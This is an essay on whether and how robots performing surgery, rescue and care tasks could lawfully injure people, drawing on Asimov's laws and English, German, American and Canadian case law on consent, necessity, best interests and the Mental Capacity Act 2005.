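# Consent, Necessity and Justified Injury: Surgical Robots, Rescue and Care Tasks

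## The rule against injury and the acts that seem to break it

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published the first of his three laws of robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". This First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and also forbids it to stand by while they come to harm. It is still the best-known rule for robots, but much ordinary work on human bodies breaks it. Surgeons cut people open. Chest compressions on someone whose heart has stopped often crack ribs. Firefighters drag casualties across rubble, physiotherapists stretch stiff joints until it hurts, and care workers wash and lift people who push them away. All of this can be lawful. The usual grounds are consent (the person has agreed to the act), necessity (the act averts a greater harm, or serves someone who cannot agree) and best interests (the standard for treating people who lack the capacity to decide).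 Machines now do some of this work or help with it, so engineers and logicians have tried to write down the conditions for each ground in a form a robot could apply.

### The First Law in the operating theatre

Suppose a robot surgeon has a patient with an inflamed appendix. To remove the appendix, the robot must cut through skin and muscle, which the first half of the law forbids. If the robot leaves it in, it may burst, and the second half forbids standing by while that happens. The law doesn't rank one half above the other. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen used life-saving surgery as an example of this problem, and *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) repeats it alongside two driving examples. A car that followed the law literally could not brake hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking gives the passengers whiplash. It might also stay in the driveway,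 because traffic always carries some risk of injury.

The other two laws do not permit surgery either. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders except where they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself where that conflicts with neither. Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, treats obeying orders as Asimov's version of acting with human consent. On that reading, consent ranks below the ban on injury, so even a patient's informed consent would not permit the operation. Hospitals work almost the other way round. A surgeon may usually cut with the patient's consent, but may not if a competent patient refuses, even when the patient will die without the operation.

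Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) opens with Andrew Martin, a robot who passes for a man, asking a robot surgeon for an operation that will eventually kill him. The surgeon takes Andrew for a human being and refuses because the operation would harm him. Refusing a fatal operation is sensible, and most human surgeons would do the same. But this surgeon drops its objection only when Andrew says he is not human, and his request alone does not change its decision. In this scene, the First Law protects human beings from harm even when they ask for it.

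Elsewhere Asimov interpreted his own law more loosely. Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) treats the fiction as a thought experiment in design and finds robots that weigh one harm against another. In the earliest story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Weighing harms would let a surgical robot operate, since a wound that heals is a smaller harm than a burst appendix. But it would also let the robot operate on a competent adult who had refused, because comparing harms takes no account of the person's own decision. The same problem arises outside surgery. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* considers an elderly person who wants to go for a steep walk. The clause on inaction would require the robot to interfere, but the essay argues that everyone, including robots, should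 respect a competent adult's decision as long as only minor injury results.

For the hardest cases, such as helping a dying person to die so that others can have the organs, Clarke mentions the practical option of keeping robots out of the operating theatre. Hospitals have not done that, and doctors have discussed robotic surgery under the three laws more than once. The *Journal of Endourology* published an article called "Three Laws of Robotics and Surgery" in 2008. In *I, Robotic Surgeon*, the physicians Spillman and Sade (2014) matched the First Law to the medical principle that physicians should not intentionally cause harm, and asked whether training young surgeons on robots, or failing to, might hurt patients. The incision itself never comes up as a harm, presumably because surgeons take it for granted that "do no harm" does not rule out a cut made in a proper operation. A machine that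 works from the wording of the rule lacks that understanding, so someone has to supply it.

### How the injury comes about

Injury here means damage to a person's body at least as serious as a bruise or a cut. A surgeon cuts the patient on purpose, because the operation cannot be done without the cut. In resuscitation, the rescuer pushes on the chest hard enough to move blood and accepts that a rib may well break, but would welcome a technique that spared the ribs. Lifting a frail person from bed to chair normally injures no one, but it carries a risk of a bruise or a fall, and the argument is about the size of the risk and the precautions needed. Washing someone who resists may leave no mark, but it can hurt, frighten or humiliate them.

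Rewordings of the First Law tend to fix one of these cases and miss another. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, offer a version in which a robot may not *intend* to injure a human being. This version allows for the cracked ribs and the accidental fall, but not clearly for the scalpel, since the surgeon does intend the cut, unless one holds that the surgeon intends only the cure. Génova and colleagues also recognize that somebody must first explain what it means for a robot to have intentions. A rule that mentions only injury also misses the resisted wash. Unless "harm" includes humiliation, the First Law forbids the appendectomy but allows a robot to scrub a patient who is struggling to get away.

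### Battery and the grades of harm

Lawyers avoid that gap by starting from touch. Battery is the wrong of touching another person, or using force on them, without lawful justification, and it requires no injury. In common-law countries it is both a crime and a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. An unwanted kiss counts, as does cutting someone's hair without asking, but jostling on a crowded train does not. English criminal law adds more serious offences according to the harm done. In *R v BM* (2018), a case about a tattooist who had removed a customer's ear, the Court of Appeal set out the definitions of the three more serious kinds of harm. The table puts them above simple battery, with an example of each that would be criminal if nothing made it lawful.

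| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Touching or force; no injury needed | Washing someone who refuses |
| Actual bodily harm | An injury to health or comfort, more than transient or trifling | Bruises from a tight grip |
| Wounding | A break through the whole skin | A surgical incision |
| Grievous bodily harm | Really serious harm | Amputating a leg |

Every operation that opens the skin meets the definition of a wound. The Court of Appeal quoted Lord Mustill, a judge in an earlier case, who said that many things surgeons do "would be very serious crimes if done by anyone else". He thought consent could not be the whole explanation, because consent alone is no defence to the degree of injury that much surgery involves. He concluded that proper medical treatment "is in a category of its own", provided there is consent or an emergency that takes its place. The court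 added that the accepted exceptions, which include surgery, boxing and tattooing, fit no universal test. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a single principle behind lawful injury and program it.

A condition such as consent can enter a legal rule through an element of an offence or as a defence. An element must be present for there to be an offence at all, while a defence answers an offence whose elements are all present. For minor touching, the absence of consent is an element, so the prosecution has to prove that the victim did not consent. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, to that effect. A nurse who takes a willing patient by the arm therefore needs no defence. Self-defence is the usual contrast, because the blow looks like a battery and the accused answers by pointing to the attack.

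A programmer can make lack of consent part of the definition of the forbidden act, or write a separate rule that lets consent override the prohibition. The choice matters most when the robot does not know whether the patient has agreed. In a criminal court, doubt about consent helps the accused. A robot that gave itself the same benefit would cut whenever it lacked proof that the patient objected. A surgical robot should instead treat the prohibition as in force until it has positive evidence of consent.

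Defences also divide into justifications, which make an act permissible, and excuses, which leave it wrong but spare the actor blame. A paramedic who cracks the ribs of a man without a pulse during chest compressions has a justification, while a bystander who panics and starts compressions on a heavy sleeper has at best an excuse. Legal theorists disagree about where reasonable mistakes belong. Excuses fit robots badly because nobody blames the machine. If a faulty sensor leads a rescue robot to break the ribs of a man who is breathing normally, the injury is unjustified, and it remains an open question which people must answer for it. The robot has also broken a prohibition, so it acquires new duties, such as stopping and getting help. The paramedic's compressions broke no prohibition, and this difference matters a great deal in logic.

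### Rules that hold "unless"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the general pattern in a 1949 paper, "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", using contract as his main example. A student can learn the positive conditions for a valid contract, such as an offer and an acceptance, and still not know what a contract is in law, because fraud, duress or insanity may defeat a contract that meets them all. Hart concluded that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures such a concept, and that its definition has to end with "unless", followed by the things that can defeat it. He called such concepts defeasible, a word from property law, where it describes an interest that ends if some stated event occurs. Battery is defeasible in the same way, since using force on someone is a wrong unless they consented, it was an emergency, or they attacked first. Hart later gave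 up the paper's main claims, which concerned what it means to say that a person performed an action, but the idea of defeasibility remained in use, and researchers have since built logics around it.

Asimov added an exception of his own to the rule against injury. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a study of written rule sets for robots, reprints his 1985 revision, in which the ban on injuring a human being holds "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics". The Zeroth Law protects humanity as a whole, so this exception doesn't help with surgery, which seldom affects anyone beyond the patient. Clarke quotes a broader exception from one of Asimov's human characters, who remarks cynically that a robot must not hurt anyone unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's ultimate good. This would permit surgery, but it is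 alarming because it would also permit almost anything else that a robot could argue for.

Careful drafting narrows an exception but does not remove what Friedrich Waismann called open texture, a term that Hart brought into legal theory. A general word such as "injure" has clear cases and others where nobody has yet settled whether it applies. A broken arm is clearly an injury, but Clarke notes that in one of Asimov's novels rebuffing a friendly gesture counts as one too. A court can settle a case like that when somebody brings it, whereas a programmer has to choose a meaning beforehand or leave the choice to the machine.

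### Whom the law addresses

Current law treats the robot as a product and imposes no duties on it. The surgeon, the operator, the employer or the manufacturer answers for what it does. Spillman and Sade attribute the autonomy in robotic surgery to the surgeon, who is responsible for preventing harm when the equipment fails and must report the malfunction. "May the robot cut?" is therefore two questions: what may these people have the machine do, and what should the machine's own rules say? The answers can differ. A hospital might lawfully use a robot whose software contains nothing about consent if the surgeon obtained consent beforehand. ROBODOC, an orthopaedic robot that cuts bone, comes close to this arrangement. It carries out its plans autonomously, but *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) says that human surgeons generate, optimise and supervise them, and that through this human check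 a machine may "vicariously" meet the duty to put the patient's health first.

A surgical robot's own rules matter more as it makes more of the decisions. SAGES's *robotic surgery*, a page from an American society of surgeons, distinguishes robots that carry out a pre-planned programme on their own, robots that the surgeon steers in real time, and robots that share control with the surgeon. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a finer scale, from 0 to 5, in *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0 the surgeon makes every movement, and at level 1 the robot guides or steadies the surgeon's hand. At level 2 the robot performs a set task, such as a row of stitches, once the surgeon starts it. At level 3 it proposes plans for the surgeon to choose or approve, at level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it needs no human. *Performance and Capability Assessment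 in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes liability as moving gradually from surgeon to manufacturer as the level rises. To sell an autonomous system, the manufacturer must show that the system operates at least as well as a human surgeon.

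## Consent: when agreeing to an injury makes it lawful

Even if a robot operates as well as a surgeon, the people who use it need a lawful ground for cutting, which will normally be the patient's consent. In English criminal law, consent alone is enough for a massage or a playful shove. It is usually not enough for actual bodily harm, which includes ordinary bruises, or for anything more serious, unless the act also belongs to a category that the courts have accepted, such as surgery.

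### The street fight

The rule took its modern form in the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980* (1981). Two youths, aged 18 and 17, argued in the street and agreed to fight. The younger was left with a bleeding nose and a bruised face. The trial judge told the jury that an agreed fight with reasonable force need not be an assault, and the jury acquitted the elder. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether the other youth's consent could be a defence.

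Lord Lane, giving the court's answer, began from the rule that an act done with consent is ordinarily not an assault. Courts make exceptions where the public interest requires them, and he held that it is against the public interest for people to cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason". Most fights are therefore unlawful even if both sides agree, whether in private or in public. He did not mean to cast doubt on the lawfulness of properly conducted sports, "reasonable surgical interference" and a few other activities, most of which he thought were needed in the public interest.

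Under this rule, using force on someone is an offence unless they consent, and consent is no defence if the force causes injury, unless there is a good reason for it. Lord Mustill later wondered whether it was "unduly complicated" to use the public interest both to cancel consent and, as a good reason, to restore it. Lord Lane's wording also covered unintended harm, so a friendly grip that left a bruise would be a crime. Later courts have been more lenient where nobody intended or foresaw an injury.

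### *R v Brown*

Twelve years later, in *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, applied the rule to a group of men who had injured one another for sexual pleasure. The facts strongly favoured a defence of consent. The men acted in private and had code words for stopping. Nobody complained or needed medical treatment, and the police found out only while investigating something else. The men pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, then appealed. The House of Lords dismissed their appeal by three votes to two.

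Lord Jauncey and Lord Lowry, in the majority, drew the line just above common assault, which requires no injury. Lord Lowry thought it much easier to tell no injury from some injury than one degree of injury from another. Lord Jauncey worried that if consent were a defence only to the lesser charge, judges would have to explain two different rules about the same act, since a jury trying a charge of wounding may convict of actual bodily harm instead. Lord Templeman put more weight on danger. The men could not predict how much harm they would do, some had used drink and drugs to obtain consent, and a code word protects someone only if the other person heeds it. The majority's speeches also show disgust at the men's sexuality throughout, which makes them a poor guide to injuries inflicted for other reasons.

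In his dissent, Lord Mustill tried to construct a scale running from a trifling touch to killing, with a critical level above which consent no longer makes the act lawful. He gave up because people seldom agree to harm in ordinary life, so nearly every case of agreed injury is a special one. He then looked for a good reason to make these private acts criminal and found none strong enough. But he admitted that if he had started where Lord Jauncey did, from a general ban on injuring people who agree to it, he would have reached a similar result. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether agreed injuries should be criminal or lawful by default.

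Lord Slynn, the other dissenter in *R v Brown*, would have let people consent to any injury short of really serious harm. In *R v BM* (2018), where a tattooist had removed a customer's ear, the Court of Appeal pointed out that neither dissenter would have gone further. So on the view of all five judges in *Brown*, a surgeon who amputates a leg needs something besides the patient's agreement.

### The medical exception

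Consent is necessary but not enough to make surgery lawful. A butcher who took out a friend's appendix at the friend's request would still commit a crime. The surgery must also be what Lord Mustill called proper medical treatment, a phrase he did not define beyond a reference to good medical practice.

*R v BM* concerned cutting by someone outside medicine. Besides the ear, the tattooist had removed another man's nipple and split a woman's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that all three customers had agreed. The tattooist's lawyer argued that the procedures were an extension of tattooing and piercing, which are lawful, and that respect for the customers' autonomy justified permitting them.

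The court rejected this but conceded that the accepted categories are "at best ad hoc" and reflect the values that judges have recognised from time to time. It found that almost all of them cover activities that may bring some social benefit, or that it would seem unreasonable to punish people for when everyone involved agrees. It would not add a category unless, perhaps, the new activity closely resembled an old one, because a criminal trial is a bad place to settle a contested question of policy. In its view, the tattooist had carried out medical procedures for no medical reason. The tattooist's customers had none of the protections that a plastic surgeon said patients get before cosmetic surgery, including at least two meetings, an explanation of the risks and a two-week cooling-off period.

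The same surgeon agreed that the ear had been removed quite cleanly, but the court held that consent as a defence "could not turn on the quality of the work". On that reasoning, a robot's precision would not bring its incisions within the medical exception. Someone qualified would have to take responsibility for the operation, under the rules that govern doctors.

Walker, in *R v BM*, an article with the same name as the case, objects that the court announced its two features but never applied them. It did not ask whether body modification has any social benefit, and "unreasonable" is so vague that each judge's own taste becomes the test. Walker also thinks that medical standards are the wrong measure for something people do for their appearance. Boxers try to hurt each other, and sometimes cause worse injuries than the tattooist did, but no judge suggests that they need a mental health assessment.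 He argues that leaving new categories to Parliament freezes the law, because Parliament has long ignored proposals to reform the 1861 Act that contains these offences. He would have judges permit injuries people agree to unless someone shows harm to others.

The judges had reasons that partly answer this objection. Removing an ear risks hearing loss and facial paralysis, and some of the people who ask for it will be vulnerable or unwell, which body modifiers are not trained to notice. These are good grounds for regulating the trade, but they don't explain why boxing is lawful, and the court did not claim that they did.

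In *Tongue Splitting, Nipple Excision, And Ear Removal*, Foster is troubled by a different inconsistency. The customer could have cut off his own ear without committing any offence, yet the man who did it for him was punished. The court replied that one person's autonomy does not extend to involving someone else in what would otherwise be a crime, but this assumed that removing the ear was a crime, which was the question the court had to decide. Foster believes the judges were really defending human dignity, and tentatively suggests that someone who mutilates another person offends against his own dignity as well as the victim's, though no judge in either case gave that reason.

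Foster also quotes the English cases on refusing treatment, which are much firmer. A competent patient may refuse for any reason or none. A competent adult's refusal is therefore nearly always enough to make an operation unlawful, although their consent is not enough on its own to make it lawful.

### When a "yes" counts

Consent is valid only if the patient has the capacity to make the particular decision and makes it freely. Lord Slynn quoted a judge who in 1872 distinguished consent from mere submission, because people may put up with something they hate. Pressure from a doctor can also undermine consent. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them they may recommend a treatment but must not press the patient to accept it.

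The leading case on informing patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. Her obstetrician knew of a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician did not mention the risk because she believed that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. Complications during the delivery left the baby with serious disabilities.

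The Supreme Court dropped the lower courts' test, which asked whether responsible doctors would also have kept quiet. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The second part of this definition comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced an operation that risked blinding the other. A percentage does not by itself determine whether a risk is material. The court also said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information and routinely demanding a signature on a form. It allowed exceptions for patients who would rather not know, for emergencies,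 and for the rare case in which the information itself would seriously damage the patient's health.

*Montgomery* was about negligence, the civil wrong of failing to take reasonable care. In English law a patient's consent is real if she understands in broad terms what the surgeon will do, so a surgeon who hides a material risk is negligent but has usually not committed battery. A hospital's records could correctly show that a patient consented even though the doctors failed in their duty to inform her.

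Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. In *Mohr v Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that the left ear was worse and operated on it instead. The court treated this as a battery, although he had meant well. Lord Slynn likewise required consent to the actual level of force. Lord Mustill distinguished agreeing to an injury from agreeing to an activity that carries a risk of it. A rugby player accepts that a tackle may break his leg, but not that an opponent may break it on purpose. Similarly, a patient who accepts a small risk of nerve damage has not agreed to have the nerve cut deliberately. A related question is whether agreeing to an operation also covers decisions that a machine makes during it.

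Patients can withdraw consent at any time, even during a procedure. In *Ciarlariello v Schacter* (1993), a case before the Supreme Court of Canada, a woman told her doctors to stop during a scan of the arteries in her brain. They stopped, she calmed down and told them to go ahead, and the next injection left her paralysed. The court held that doctors must stop when a patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would endanger her life or cause immediate and serious harm to her health. The doctors had done so, and her second agreement was valid. A surgical robot would need to be able to stop when told and to recognise when stopping at once would be more dangerous than continuing.

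### Germany, the United States and Canada

German courts use different reasoning to find an operation lawful. In 1894 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, ruled on a surgeon in Hamburg who had amputated a young girl's tuberculous foot against her father's wishes. Although the operation was medically sound and successful, the court held that it was a bodily injury under the Criminal Code and that a doctor's good purpose could not justify it without consent. German courts still take this view. Many German academics reject it because it puts a surgeon who heals in the same class as someone who stabs.

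Under section 228 of the German Criminal Code, injuring someone who consented is unlawful only if the act offends good morals despite the consent. This is close to the default Lord Mustill wanted. In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice applied the section to a man who had choked his partner at her request and killed her. The court considered how dangerous the act was to life and gave no weight to the sexual motive, so the men in *Brown* might well have been acquitted in Germany.

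Section 630d of the German Civil Code, in force since 2013, requires doctors to obtain consent before any medical measure. The patient may withdraw consent at any time, in any form and without giving reasons. Consent is valid only if the patient has been properly informed. A German surgeon who conceals an important risk may therefore have no valid consent, which would make the operation an unlawful injury. An English surgeon who did the same would normally face only a claim in negligence.

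The Model Penal Code is a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from. Under section 2.11, consent is a defence to causing bodily injury if the injury is not serious, which is roughly where Lord Slynn wanted to draw the line. Consent is also a defence to causing serious injury if the injury is a foreseeable hazard of a lawful sport or other lawful joint activity, or if the consent helps to establish a justification found elsewhere in the code, as it does for surgery. Section 3.08 justifies a doctor's use of force if the treatment is of a recognised form, the doctor believes that it will promote the patient's health, and the patient consents or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. The drafters stated as conditions much of what Lord Mustill left implicit in the word "proper".

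The wording of a statute does not always settle whether consent makes an injury lawful. Canada's Criminal Code defines assault as applying force to someone without their consent. In *R v Jobidon* (1991), two men agreed to fight outside a bar in Ontario. The first punch knocked one of them unconscious, the other went on hitting him, and he died. The majority of the Supreme Court held that consent to a fight is no defence where the fighters cause serious or non-trivial harm, although the statute contains no such limit. Justice Sopinka agreed with the conviction but objected that his colleagues were widening an offence that Parliament had defined. He preferred the simpler ground that the man was no longer consenting once he was unconscious.

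### Element or defence

The judges in *Brown* also disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove that the victims did not consent. Lord Lane had called the absence of consent an essential element of assault. Lord Jauncey said that, if he had to choose, he would call consent a defence, while Lord Slynn put the burden of proof on the prosecution.

Ayesha (2026), in *Does the Judicial Restriction of Consent Under Section 47*, identifies a puzzle in the first view. The offence of causing actual bodily harm requires an underlying assault or battery. If consent means that there was no battery, the more serious offence seems to lack an element it requires. Lord Lane's answer was in effect that consent loses its usual force when there is injury, so the blow counts as an assault. The puzzle does not arise on Lord Jauncey's view, because the blow was an assault from the start and consent is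 a defence only to the mildest kind of assault.

Whether consent is a defence or its absence is an element of the offence affects who has to prove what. In 1934 the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed a man's conviction for caning a girl of seventeen, partly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on who had to prove consent. If the absence of consent is an element, the prosecution must always prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If consent is a defence, the accused must first point to some evidence of it. In England the prosecution normally then has to disprove the defence, so the difference is small in most criminal trials.

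English and German law differ more in civil cases than in criminal ones over who must prove consent. In *Freeman v Home Office* (1984), an English judge held that a prisoner who complained of being injected against his will had to prove that he had not consented. Under the German Civil Code, the doctor must prove both that the patient consented and that the patient was given an explanation first.

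The label also matters when the patient consents but the surgeon doesn't know it. Suppose a surgeon operates without asking, and the patient had privately agreed. If the absence of consent is an element of battery, that element is missing and there is no battery, though there may be an attempted battery. If consent is a justification, many lawyers would say that the surgeon cannot rely on consent he did not know about.

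### What consent changes

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with the example of a borrowed car. The owner has a right that others not take her car. By consenting, she waives that right and releases the borrower from the matching duty. Philosophers call this ability a normative power because she changes someone else's obligations just by exercising her will. The waiver removes only the duty owed to her, so taking the car may still be wrong for another reason, such as her family needing it. The limits on consent in *Brown* make more sense on this account. A judge in an 1882 prize-fighting case had similarly said that a man may give up his own civil rights but cannot bargain away the public's interests.

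Philosophers who hold the mental-state view, among them Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, think that consent takes effect as soon as the person inwardly waives the right, and that telling the other person only lets them know. They compare consent to abandoning property, which the owner can do without informing anyone. Heidi Hurd is an early source for this view. Tom Dougherty instead compares consent to promising, which requires communication. Victor Tadros thinks consent requires at least an attempt to communicate, because it is meant to change how the other person deliberates. Renzo thinks the comparisons to property and promising beg the question, since each side picks a power that already works the way it believes consent does.

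Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, doubts that consent is only about control. He imagines a woman who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to touch her against her will. She controls what happens to her, but if she needs the barrier, something is badly wrong with the marriage, because her husband does not treat her lack of consent as a reason not to touch her. Like the barrier, a lock that stops a surgical robot until someone records the patient's consent gives the patient control. Healey's argument is mainly about close relationships, however, and control may be all that a patient wants from a machine.

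Renzo takes a position between the two camps. He argues that full consent requires both that the patient has inwardly agreed and that the other person is responding to that agreement. If the surgeon cuts without checking and the patient happens to have agreed, the consent is defective. It still releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but the surgeon owes the patient something, such as an apology or an explanation. A robot programmed to acquire new duties only after breaking a rule would miss this case, because it would owe the patient an explanation without having broken any duty that depended on consent.

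## Necessity and best interests: lawful injury without consent

An unconscious patient can neither form nor communicate consent to an operation. Other adults cannot consent because they have never been able to understand what an operation is. *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), known as *Re F*, was the first case in which the House of Lords considered whether doctors may lawfully treat such adults.

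### The sterilisation of F

F was 36 and had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14. She had the verbal ability of a child of two and the general understanding of a child of four or five. She had willingly started a sexual relationship with another patient and apparently enjoyed it. Pregnancy would have been disastrous for her, because she would not have understood what was happening. She could not use the pill reliably, and if a coil had caused an infection, she could not have described the symptoms. Her mother and the health authority wanted surgeons to sterilise her by tying her fallopian tubes.

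By the time the case reached the House of Lords, nobody disputed that the operation was in her best interests. But nobody could consent for her. A court could consent on behalf of a child, but its similar power over adults had ended in 1960. Counsel for the Official Solicitor, a public officer who looks after the interests of people who cannot conduct their own case, argued that without such a power, any treatment of adults who could not consent was unlawful. Lord Goff called this startling, since people had cared for the unconscious for centuries without anyone suggesting that it was illegal.

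Lord Bridge said doctors would face a dilemma, because treating the patient might be trespass to the person, the civil wrong that includes battery, and not treating the patient might breach their duty of care. His solution was to apply one standard to both, so that a doctor who gives appropriate treatment with due skill and care is liable for neither. The robot surgeon with the appendicitis patient faces much the same dilemma under Asimov's First Law.

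### Lord Goff's principle

Lord Goff started from the principle that every person's body is inviolate, and relied on necessity to justify treatment without consent. An earlier court had compared such treatment to jostling in a crowd, which is lawful because everybody puts up with it. He rejected the comparison because even minor medical treatment normally requires consent.

English law already recognised two kinds of necessity. Public necessity covers interfering with another person's property for the public good, as when people destroyed houses to stop the Great Fire of London in 1666. Private necessity covers interfering with it to save oneself or one's own property, for example by going onto a neighbour's land to stop a fire spreading to one's own. Lord Goff identified a third kind, in which someone acts to help the person he interferes with. He said that a man who seizes another and drags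 him out of the path of an oncoming vehicle "commits no wrong". Presumably this is still true if the rescued man breaks a wrist as he falls.

He took the conditions for this third kind partly from old cases about ships' captains who had to act for owners they could not reach. Both must hold:

1. It is necessary to act, and it is not practicable to communicate with the person.
2. The act is what a reasonable person would do in all the circumstances, acting in that person's best interests.

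Lord Goff also ruled out officious intervention. Nobody may step in if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or if the act goes against the known wishes of the person concerned, so far as that person can form them rationally.

Neither condition requires an emergency. Emergencies matter because they leave no time to ask for consent, but F could not have answered however long her doctors waited. How long the incapacity will last affects how much the helper may do. A surgeon who amputates an unconscious passenger's leg to free him from a train wreck should do only what is reasonably required before the passenger wakes up and can decide for himself. If the incapacity is permanent, there is no point in waiting, so carers may give routine dental treatment, dress the person and put them to bed.

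"Necessity" is a slightly misleading name. Lord Goff rejected one Court of Appeal judge's view that the treatment itself must be shown to be necessary. On Lord Brandon's account, the necessity is for somebody qualified to decide for a person who cannot. But he also held that an operation is in a patient's best interests only if it is meant to save her life, improve her physical or mental health, or keep it from getting worse.

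For doctors, the judges measured the second condition by the ordinary negligence test of the time, which was whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what the doctor did. The Court of Appeal had wanted a stricter test, but Lord Brandon thought that would deny these patients treatment that other people could have. But responsible doctors can disagree, so both operating and not operating may pass the test. In 2000 the Court of Appeal dealt with this by treating the duty to act in the patient's best interests as separate from the duty not to be negligent.

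Lord Griffiths would have gone further and made sterilisation unlawful without the High Court's approval. He worried that carers might propose the operation for their own convenience or through a well-meant mistake. He admitted that this would be new law, but judges already forbade certain injuries to people who agreed to them, as in the street-fight case of 1981, and he argued that they could also forbid an injury to a woman who was unable to agree. The other four judges did not think they had the power to do this, but said that, as good practice, doctors should ask the court beforehand to declare the operation lawful. Lord Griffiths accepted this as "second best".

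### The Mental Capacity Act

Parliament put most of this into statute for England and Wales in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The common law still covers people who have capacity but whom nobody can ask in time, such as a pedestrian who has not seen the car. Under section 5, a carer or doctor has protection from liability if all of these conditions hold:

1. The act is connected with the person's care or treatment.
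2. Before acting, the carer takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity to decide the matter.
3. When acting, the carer reasonably believes that the person lacks that capacity.
4. The carer also reasonably believes that the act is in the person's best interests.

The carer is then in the same legal position as if the person had been able to consent and had consented. According to the official notes to the Act, this gives no protection against a claim for negligence, because consent would not have given any either. A surgeon may lawfully open an unconscious patient's abdomen and still be liable for doing it negligently. The third and fourth conditions concern the carer's beliefs, so a carer who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. If a robot provides the care, it is unclear whose belief would count.

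Section 4 sets out how to decide what is in a person's best interests. The decision-maker must not rely merely on the person's age or appearance, must consider whether they are likely to regain capacity, and must involve them as far as possible. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and the views of relatives and carers whom it is practicable to consult. The Act thus makes consulting relatives a duty, where Lord Goff had treated it as good practice. A decision about whether life-sustaining treatment is in the person's best interests must not be motivated by a desire to bring about their death. A decision-maker who has followed these steps complies with the section if they reasonably believe that what they do or decide is in the person's best interests.

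Restraint has its own rules in section 6. A carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or by restricting their movement, whether or not they resist. Besides the conditions in section 5, two more must hold:

1. The carer reasonably believes that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person.
2. The restraint is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is.

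The notes on section 6 give pulling someone away from a road, fastening their seat belt and sedating them for treatment as examples of restraint. The restraint must be to prevent harm to the person restrained, so section 6 does not allow a carer to hold someone down merely to finish washing them sooner.

Sections 24 to 26 let adults with capacity refuse a treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and covers the proposed treatment, it binds doctors as if the patient had made it at that moment. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Carers must also respect decisions by an attorney the person appointed or a court-appointed deputy, within the limits of their authority. If a dispute over such a decision goes to court, doctors may keep the patient alive and prevent serious deterioration until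 the court decides.

### Bournewood

The main objection to common-law necessity was that it lacked a procedure. The leading example is the House of Lords' *In re L* (1998), often called *Bournewood* after the hospital. L was a 48-year-old autistic man who could not speak. After more than thirty years in hospital, he had moved in with paid carers, who regarded him as one of the family. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre and banged his head against a wall. A doctor sedated him, an ambulance took him to hospital, and a psychiatrist admitted him. She did not use her statutory power to detain him because he did not resist, but she would have used it if he had. The hospital kept him even though his carers wanted him back.

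All five judges held that the hospital had acted lawfully on the ground of necessity, and three of them thought that it had not detained L at all. Lord Steyn called the idea that L was free to go "a fairy tale", and agreed with the result only because he could see no other way to read the legislation. Patients detained under the Mental Health Act 1983 had the protection of time limits, second opinions on some treatments and access to a tribunal. L had none of these, and necessity left the hospital's staff in "effective and unqualified control". But extending the Act to patients like him would have been expensive. The Mental Health Act Commission estimated that it would add 22,000 detained patients on any one day to the existing 13,000 or so.

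Two years later, the Court of Appeal used necessity to let judges decide where an eighteen-year-old woman should live and which relatives she could see. In *Widening the 'Bournewood Gap'?*, Hewitt objected that Lord Steyn had wanted to protect people like her from professionals, whereas this ruling gave professionals a larger role in acting for them.

L's case then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *HL v United Kingdom* (2004) that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty. The judges accepted that his condition justified detaining him, and they did not doubt the doctors' good faith. But no rules determined who could propose his admission, for what purpose or for how long. Nobody had to keep checking that he still needed to be there, and he had no representative who could object for him. The lack of these safeguards violated his right to liberty under Article 5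 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This reasoning also raises a problem for programming Lord Goff's two conditions into a machine, because even if the machine applied both correctly every time, nobody independent would be checking its decisions.

Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, in force since April 2009, under which a hospital or care home needs an independent assessment and a time-limited authorisation. Hewitt had already doubted in *Bournewouldn't* (2007) that they would close the gap. Parliament later passed a replacement scheme, but the government postponed it in April 2023, according to Newham Council's *Mental capacity and deprivation of liberty safeguards*.

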